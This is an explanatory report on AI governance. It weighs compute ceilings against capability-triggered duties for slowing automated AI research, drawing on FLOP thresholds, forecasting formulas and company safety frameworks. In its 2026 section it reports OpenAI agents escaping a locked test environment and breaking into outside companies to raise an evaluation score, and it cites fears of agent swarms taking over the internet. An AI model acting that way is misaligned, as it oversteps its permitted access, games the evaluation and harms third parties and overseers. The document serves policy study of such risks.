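# Combining compute caps with capability-triggered obligations on automated AI research

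## Automated AI research and the two kinds of limit

Automated AI research is work on improving AI, such as finding ideas, writing code, running experiments and training models, that is done wholly or largely by AI systems. Companies now hand a growing share of this work to their own models, and some of their leaders want a way to slow it down. Proposals draw on two kinds of limit. A compute ceiling is a fixed limit on computing power that applies regardless of how the AI performs on tests. A capability trigger is a measured level of research capability at which a developer takes on stated duties, such as tighter security, outside review or a halt. Research capability means how well an AI does AI research or how much it speeds up the people who do it. A layered regime applies both limits to the same developers, and nobody has yet run one for AI research.

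### What the computing power is for

An AI company uses its chips for several jobs. The best known is the final training run, which adjusts a large network's internal numbers, first using huge amounts of text and then using practice tasks. Before that, the company runs smaller experiments to try out new network designs or new mixes of data. A model also uses computing power every time it runs, so the company needs chips to answer paying customers and to run research agents, which are AI models that write code, launch experiments and read the results with little supervision.

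*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative example of how a company might divide its computing power. In it, 64% goes to research that makes AI more capable, 19% to serving customers, and another 2% to serving customers whose exchanges feed back into training. Filters that watch for misuse take 4%, research with little effect on capability takes 4%, and 7% sits idle. The little public evidence also suggests that serving customers takes a minority of computing power. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

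Research compute is the compute used to make AI more capable, through experiments, training or agents. Agents may still use only a modest share of it. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research and development computing during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A limit on that share alone would have left most of the company's research compute unrestricted.

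Chips alone do not determine how capable a model becomes. Method matters too: how engineers build the network, which data it learns from, how well the code uses the hardware. Suppose a company's chips can train a certain model in 90 days, and a researcher then finds a way to reach the same result with half the arithmetic. The company can now train that model in 45 days. Or it can spend the full 90 on a better model that would earlier have needed twice as many chips. Effective compute is the quantity that combines the two:

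effective compute = computing power × efficiency of the methods, relative to a base year

If computing power stays the same and efficiency doubles, effective compute doubles.

### Why a fixed stock of chips does not fix the pace

AI systems now do some of the research that finds better methods. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make that code run as fast as possible while the output still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic points out that these are not speed-ups of real training runs, because the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code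 leaves, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing the models with each other and with a skilled person.

In a second experiment, closer to ordinary research, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. This roughly reflects the state of AI systems in mid-2026, which were strong at carrying out research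 toward a goal and much weaker at deciding which goals were worth pursuing.

If that boundary disappeared, recursive self-improvement would follow. Anthropic defines this as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that it had not happened and was not inevitable. But partial automation already creates a feedback loop. Agents find a way to train with less compute, so the next model is more capable, and better at research, with the same number of chips. If the agents also find a way to run models with less compute, the company can run more of them at once on those chips.

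The parts of the loop that stay slow limit how fast the whole loop can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the research work ten times faster and the other 20% goes at the old speed, the research as a whole goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole would go only 5 times faster. Human code review became one of these slow parts at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

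Experiments could also limit progress, though opinions differ. Testing an idea about training requires chips. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes sceptics of recursive self-improvement, including Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who points to "data and compute bottlenecks". If he is right, progress under a fixed stock of chips would slow down however good the agents became, which is an argument that a compute ceiling would work. Anthropic's account of full automation leaves open whether the pace would depend on the supply of computing power or on how quickly the AI discovers new efficiencies. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, but not how well an agent chooses them or how much it learns from each.

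### A limit on an input and a limit on a result

The two kinds of limit differ in what triggers them. A compute ceiling limits chips, hours of chip time, or FLOP (the individual arithmetic operations in a training run), all of which an auditor can count. Anthropic described computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, calls this kind of rule unconditional. His example is a 10% cap on the share of computing power that may go to AI research, in force throughout (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

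A cap can also apply only to training runs. Lifland thinks this is a much weaker option because experiments would continue, and the improvements they yield would accumulate unused in what he calls a "software overhang". A rival could steal these improvements in the meantime, and the next large training run would use them all at once.

The other kind of limit is triggered by a measured result. It derives from if-then commitments, an AI policy idea that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the standard account of their form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in ..." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release, or development itself, until they are. Karnofsky called X a tripwire. In his example, X is the ability to coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing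 a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get that help from the model and that terrorists be very unlikely to be able to steal the model.

By the time Karnofsky wrote, three companies had frameworks of this type, and they differed in how tightly they joined the "if" to the "then":

- OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It would release only models at medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would go on developing only those at high or below.
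- Anthropic defined a ladder of safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories, in which each step up in capability called for stricter security. It committed to pause when it could not keep up.
- Google DeepMind listed critical capability levels and a range of possible mitigations, but left the matching of one to the other for case-by-case decision.

Sixteen companies had announced that they would write something similar. Others wanted developers to act together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for a joint halt when tests find dangerous abilities, drew on a survey of 51 experts and reports that 93% of them thought a laboratory should pause in that situation.

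Part of the appeal of if-then commitments was political. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the second person believes it will require little beyond testing. A compute cap doesn't allow this kind of agreement, because it restricts the developer from the first day.

Applying the form to automated AI research means replacing X with research capability. This tripwire is less clear than Karnofsky's, because an amateur with an AI adviser either produces the weapon or doesn't, while research speeds up by degrees and someone has to decide how much speedup triggers the obligations.

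Each limit has a weakness when used alone. A compute cap doesn't stop methods from improving, so a developer can stay within it while its models grow steadily more capable. A capability trigger depends on a test, and if that test runs late or underestimates the model, the developer's obligations won't begin when they should. This second weakness is a current concern because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

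One natural response is to use both limits. The compute ceiling would still hold if the capability tests failed, and the capability trigger would catch gains that better methods had produced without exceeding the ceiling. The question here is whether the combination would work that way. Using both also means verifying two things, and the results can conflict. A developer may be well below its ceiling when a test result requires it to stop, or at its ceiling with models found harmless in every test. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A layered regime has to specify all of that for both limits, as well as which limit governs when they conflict.

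### How the question became urgent in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the following day, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi reprinted most of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers saw "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and noted that any company or country that slowed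 down alone would be at a competitive disadvantage. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause or specify what the tools should be.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable and no better behaved, could take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it making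 the models safe. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. The critic Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agreed that an unregulated race was the worst arrangement available, but he objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company currently in the lead. His objection bears on the choice between limits because an outsider can count chips without trusting the company's judgement about its own models, while a trigger that the company tests for itself requires a good deal of that trust.

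By the end of the year there were concrete proposals of both kinds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested "common limits" tied mainly to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in August, started instead with limits on how companies use their computing power. One option in the plan would require them to use perhaps 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety work open to public view, leaving very little for making models more capable. The government would also measure capabilities and adjust those shares based on the results.

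## The compute ceiling

A compute ceiling can apply to the total computation used in one training run, the speed of a group of linked chips, or the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. The choice matters a great deal for automated research, which needs chips year-round to run experiments and agents but only occasionally needs them for very large training runs.

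### What each ceiling restrains

Suppose a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip that performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Together, the chips could perform 10^20 FLOP per second at full speed. Real training reaches perhaps half of that, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a little over three weeks.

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per training run would stop this company from doing larger runs. It could still do about fifteen runs of that size in a year, or use all its chips for experiments and research agents instead, which is why Lifland considers such a cap weak. The ceiling might speed up the search for better methods, because chips that would have been used for months on one giant run could be used for experiments.

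A ceiling on speed applies to whatever the chips are doing. If no cluster could exceed 10^19 FLOP per second, the company would have to split its chips into ten separate clusters, and a 10^26 run on one of them would take nearly eight months. But the split would hurt training much more than research agents. Chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data to train a model together, but far less to run a finished one, so the ten clusters could run about as many research agents as one big cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests exploiting this difference by connecting chips with slow cables, so that they can run models but not train them.

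A research share cap restricts the experiments and agents directly. Dean and Larsen's version also covers generating and filtering training data, and any work that helps both safety and capabilities. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their computing power, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

The share cap doesn't limit how many chips a company owns. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company cut its research share from 64%, the figure in Dean and Larsen's example, to 15%, its research compute would fall by a factor of 4.3. If its total compute then grew fourfold a year, its research compute would return to its old level in just over a year.

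### The proposed numbers

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of the proposals include numbers: *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

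| Proposal | Banned training run (FLOP) | Run needing a licence or monitoring (FLOP) | Banned cluster speed (FLOP per second) | Speed needing a licence or monitoring (FLOP per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Building the Pause Button | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| A Narrow Path | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
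| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The strictest and loosest bans on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. Limits on cluster speed also restrict how large a training run can be in practice. The fastest cluster allowed under *A Narrow Path*, roughly 10,000 H100s, would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would stop most developers long before the training limit did. Under Aguirre's speed limit, the same run would take just under four months.

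Existing laws use similar figures to decide who takes on extra duties, not to ban anything. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds noted that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10^26. The reader warned that regulators might find a ban at 10^24 extreme, but suspected that the legal figures were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis.

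### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's proposal is the most detailed of the four. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely, which the authors think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the thresholds.

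The rules on training depend on the size of the run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement bans training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
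- Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP.

The last rule covers models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody could stop people from using the downloadable models, but a limit on further training could prevent people from greatly improving them.

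The technical body could also pause a monitored run if the model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, so even this agreement, which relies mainly on fixed numbers, allows some decisions based on results. Conversely, the body could approve larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

To enforce its training limits, the agreement also restricts unmonitored hardware. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. A private cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the monitored range begins, and about two years to reach 10^24, where the banned range begins.

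Because better methods would let people do more with the same FLOP, the agreement also restricts research. It covers:

- methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training across many sites or otherwise evading the thresholds;
- better AI chips and better ways of making them.

The technical body would sort this research into a banned category and a controlled one, which governments would monitor. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosis or materials science, would remain legal. To find violations, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. The authors think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also get indirect evidence from the approved runs, since an unfamiliar technique in the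 training code would suggest that someone had done banned research.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. They chose to cap FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and by the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the model already exists. The ceiling is a deliberately cautious guess, a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model in 2025 that they did not think dangerous. They wanted a margin because they expected the agreement to take effect one or two years later, when the same FLOP would produce a better model.

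MIRI admits that this is a gamble. MIRI assumes that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins. It also assumes that 10^22 FLOP, the most anyone could use without inspection, is too little even with methods developed in secret. One commenter thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough. A single H100 could perform that much computation in a little over a day, so if the commenter is right, no limit on chips would be practical to enforce.

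A more immediate problem for automated research is that the agreement controls the creation of new models much more tightly than the use of old ones. The August 2025 proposal said that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by being run. It warned that if someone trained a model that could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people run models, which is harder to verify than training. The models of 2026 already do a large part of AI research. Under the draft agreement, a company could keep running them on monitored chips, and preventing them from searching for better methods would depend largely on the research ban.

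### How better methods erode a FLOP ceiling

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency amount to about sixfold a year. If this continues, the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls by the same factor. A model that needs R FLOP today will fit under a ceiling of C FLOP after

t = ln(R / C) / ln(6) years.

If a model needs 10^27 FLOP and the ceiling is 10^26, this gives a delay of ln(10) / ln(6) years, or about 15 months. At the older estimate of threefold a year, which Scher and colleagues used, the delay would be about 25 months. Even a ceiling of 10^24 would delay the model by less than four years at the sixfold rate.

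The average also hides sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed for a given result by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A similar discovery under a ceiling could use up more than a year's margin at once, with little warning.

However, the example assumes that efficiency keeps rising at the old rate, and whether it does depends on the type of ceiling. A limit on single training runs does not restrict experiments with new methods, so efficiency gains would continue to erode the ceiling at the same rate. Those gains slow if the limit applies to research compute, because fewer experiments can be run.

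Lowering the ceiling as training becomes more efficient would make it harder to enforce, because smaller training runs need fewer chips and fewer chips are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, which draw 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about 15 months.

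Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion of the disclosure, the figure includes training after pretraining. A ceiling of 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, and the 10^27 limits in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are ten times higher. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak speed could complete a 10^26 run in under eight months, so a data centre near the limit of what satellites can find could train such a model.

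According to backslashN, this was bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring chips, such as Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown. Plan A would let researchers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would already be watching every cluster big enough to make dangerous use of them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most Claude models but perhaps not the largest. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 had needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that methods available since then would reduce this to about 10^26, and that Anthropic's next big run would take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, a ceiling of 10^26 would still restrict the best models, but a ceiling of 10^27 would not restrict any until the next generation. The higher ceilings were probably meant to leave a much larger margin.

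### How much a research share cap would slow progress

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for the period when AI systems improve AI so fast that progress accelerates sharply. They don't think a year is enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable agreement. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any one detail. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, likewise value the cap mainly because it would slow research immediately.

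A simple formula from a debate about Anthropic gives a sense of how large the effect might be. The evaluator METR had measured how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, and part of the acceleration is due to those chips. METR's evidence is hard for others to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

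Tadepalli's calculation uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI agents. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by about 1.37. Neither input is much use without the other, since researchers without chips can't test their ideas.

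If a company cuts its research share from 64% to 15% and keeps its labour the same, its pace falls to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52%, of what it was. A year's work would then take about 23 months. This matches Dean and Larsen's estimate for an intelligence explosion that would otherwise have been a year away, but both figures are rough, so their agreement isn't strong evidence for either.

Under the same formula, the company would need 3.3 times as much research labour to cancel the cut, since 3.3^0.55 is about 1.9, just enough to make up for the lost compute. It would struggle to hire that many good researchers, so the extra labour would have to come from AI.

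But AI labour also runs on the capped chips. If agents take 12% of research compute, as they did at Anthropic in July, a company that uses 64% of its compute for research runs them on nearly 8% of its chips. Running 3.3 times as many of the same agents would take about 25% of its chips, more than the entire 15% allowance, leaving nothing for experiments or training.

In the extreme case, AI does all of a company's research and the number of agents falls in proportion to the chips. Labour, compute and the pace of research all drop to 23% of their old levels. To return to the old pace, each chip would have to produce about 14 times as much research labour as before. More efficient ways of running models and smarter models could each provide some of that increase. A share cap doesn't directly limit either, though it slows the research that leads to them.

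Simulations with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model suggest that a tenfold cut in research compute would cause about a sixfold slowdown, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. Greenblatt's formula gives only 2.8 with labour held constant. One reason for the difference is that the simulations cut the chips for agents and final training as well as those for experiments. Another is that a better method doesn't improve an AI model until the company trains with it. After a tenfold cut, the company trains at a tenth of its old speed, so it takes longer to benefit from its discoveries. Scaled to the 4.3-fold cut in the example, the simulated slowdown is about threefold.

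An earlier model is more optimistic still about what a ceiling could do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months while computing power also grew exponentially. Their model of better methods is

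dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. In the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. It follows that if the growth of computing power halves, the growth of task length halves too. If research compute stopped growing altogether, progress would slow towards a halt.

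As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the training methods stay the same but the compute varies. Task length rose with training compute roughly as their theoretical model requires. They describe this evidence as limited, and it doesn't test how researchers find better methods.

The main model leaves out research labour. The paper states that this rules out a "software-only singularity", meaning runaway progress from better software with no extra chips. Leaving out labour may have been a fair approximation while people did nearly all the research. For automated research, it assumes the answer to the main question, which is whether AI labour can keep progress going without more chips.

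An appendix to the paper adds labour, replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is labour and α is its weight. If the stock of chips is fixed but better methods let it supply proportionally more AI labour, L rises in step with A, and the growth rate of A varies as A^(αλ−β). If αλ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and fixing the stock of chips doesn't prevent an explosion. If αλ is smaller than β, progress gradually slows. Greenblatt's formula corresponds to αλ = 0.55, so under that formula the outcome would depend on whether β is above or below 0.55.

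Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes the more worrying view that a shortage of chips might not hold back such an explosion until its late stages. No company has yet fully automated its research under a fixed stock of chips, so nobody has measured this directly. A ceiling would slow progress in either case, since fewer experiments and agents mean fewer discoveries per month, but it is much less certain that it would also stop progress from accelerating.

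The benefit also depends on what happens to the chips that a cap takes away from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and customers, under a regulator that limits both the loss to customers and the delay to new capabilities. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance to 51% in the model. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point. The 75% is an assumption, and because the model limits delay, it can't show the benefit of a cap that causes a very long delay. But the result is a reason to doubt that slowing capabilities research does much good by itself when the company could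 get chips for safety research elsewhere.

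## The capability trigger and the duties it sets off

Research capability has no agreed unit, so anyone who writes a capability trigger has to choose what to measure. The four groups of candidates are scores on research tasks, the observed speed-up of a company's research, the share of that research that AI does, and general indicators of model capability. The choice determines who holds the evidence, and in late 2026 it would also have determined whether the trigger had gone off.

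### What a trigger can measure

Test scores are the easiest evidence for an outsider to check, but they become less informative as models approach full marks. Anyone with access to a model can run the same test. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed two of the three AI research tasks that would require more than 40 hours. As of October 2026, METR's test of how long a task AI agents can complete had no scores for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

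Tests also tend to cover the parts of research that are easy to grade. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues tried to avoid this with a method they call shadow evaluation. They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's research question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing per paper. The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), but it settled on a hypothesis too early and reviewed its own work too leniently. The papers' own authors scored the results 2 out of 6 on one project and 1 out of 6 on the other. A regulator would struggle to use this method routinely, since each round needs willing authors and papers that are not in the models' training data.

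The observed speed-up of research is closer to what people fear, but the company holds nearly all the data. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the result also depends heavily on which kind of progress is measured. Suppose AI doubles a company's overall rate of progress while its computing power grows no faster than before. If chips had supplied a third of the growth in effective compute and better methods the rest, methods must now improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If chips had supplied half, methods must improve 3 times as fast.

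Better methods in turn depend on research compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, which is close to the weights in Greenblatt's formula, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times faster would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace. Cotra's final guess, which she calls very uncertain, is that doubling overall progress takes roughly ten times as much labour. A trigger set at "twice the research labour" would therefore go off long before one set at "twice the progress".

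Companies can ask their staff how much AI helps, but the answers are hard to trust. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered METR's earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Counting code can also overstate how much AI helps. If researchers spend half their time on other work that has to keep pace with the code, they can use at most twice as much code, however fast an AI writes it. Readers raised this point in a discussion of an estimate by Kwa, a METR researcher, whose colleagues disagree about how to model it.

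The share of research that AI does is easier to track over time. Anthropic, for example, estimated that AI-driven research took 12% of its research and development computing in one week of July. Another measure is the share of code changes that a person had to steer or contribute to, which Google DeepMind put at about 88% in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

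AI's share of research work can give some warning, but it is a poor measure of how much the research has sped up. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up rises from 5 times to 20 times as AI's share goes from 80% to 95%, so a small error in measuring a high share could hide most of the acceleration. Different shares also measure different things. An agent that uses 12% of the compute might produce far more or far less than 12% of the useful ideas.

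General indicators don't measure research at all. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from results on many benchmarks. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its basic form,

predicted score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting this to all the results at once gives each model a single number.

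Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's because few benchmarks link the two sets, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains. Either index could rise because a model got better at something with no bearing on AI research. A rule would also need to account for the scores' margins of error. Epoch AI put GPT-5.2 at 152.0 in December 2025, with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0. A trigger at 150 would have gone off on the central estimate but not on the lower bound.

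### The companies' thresholds

The companies' safety frameworks still take the if-then form, and the developer sets the "if" in advance, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body. The main thresholds for automated AI research come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026 version), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025).

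| Threshold | What sets it off | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | Progress runs, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research | Public risk reports; no promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI: High | Models help as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Security at OpenAI's High standard |
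| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards at its Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security at about level 3 of the five that the research organisation RAND defined; review of a safety case |
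| Google DeepMind: automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Security at about RAND's level 4; review of a safety case |

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research, because such models can have major effects before any customer sees them.

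Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, and OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic used to have a duty to pause, but in February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments. Its policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from stricter safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That describes the problem fairly, but after the change, passing Anthropic's threshold commits the company to much less than it would have in 2025.

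OpenAI says it paused the training of its top models in September 2026, which suggests that a leading developer can stop for a while. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants.

### Four measurements that disagree

METR made the most detailed attempt to measure a speed-up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3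 or 3.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and it fell to 1.4 when models from other developers were added. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

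Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, the figure Tadepalli disputes.

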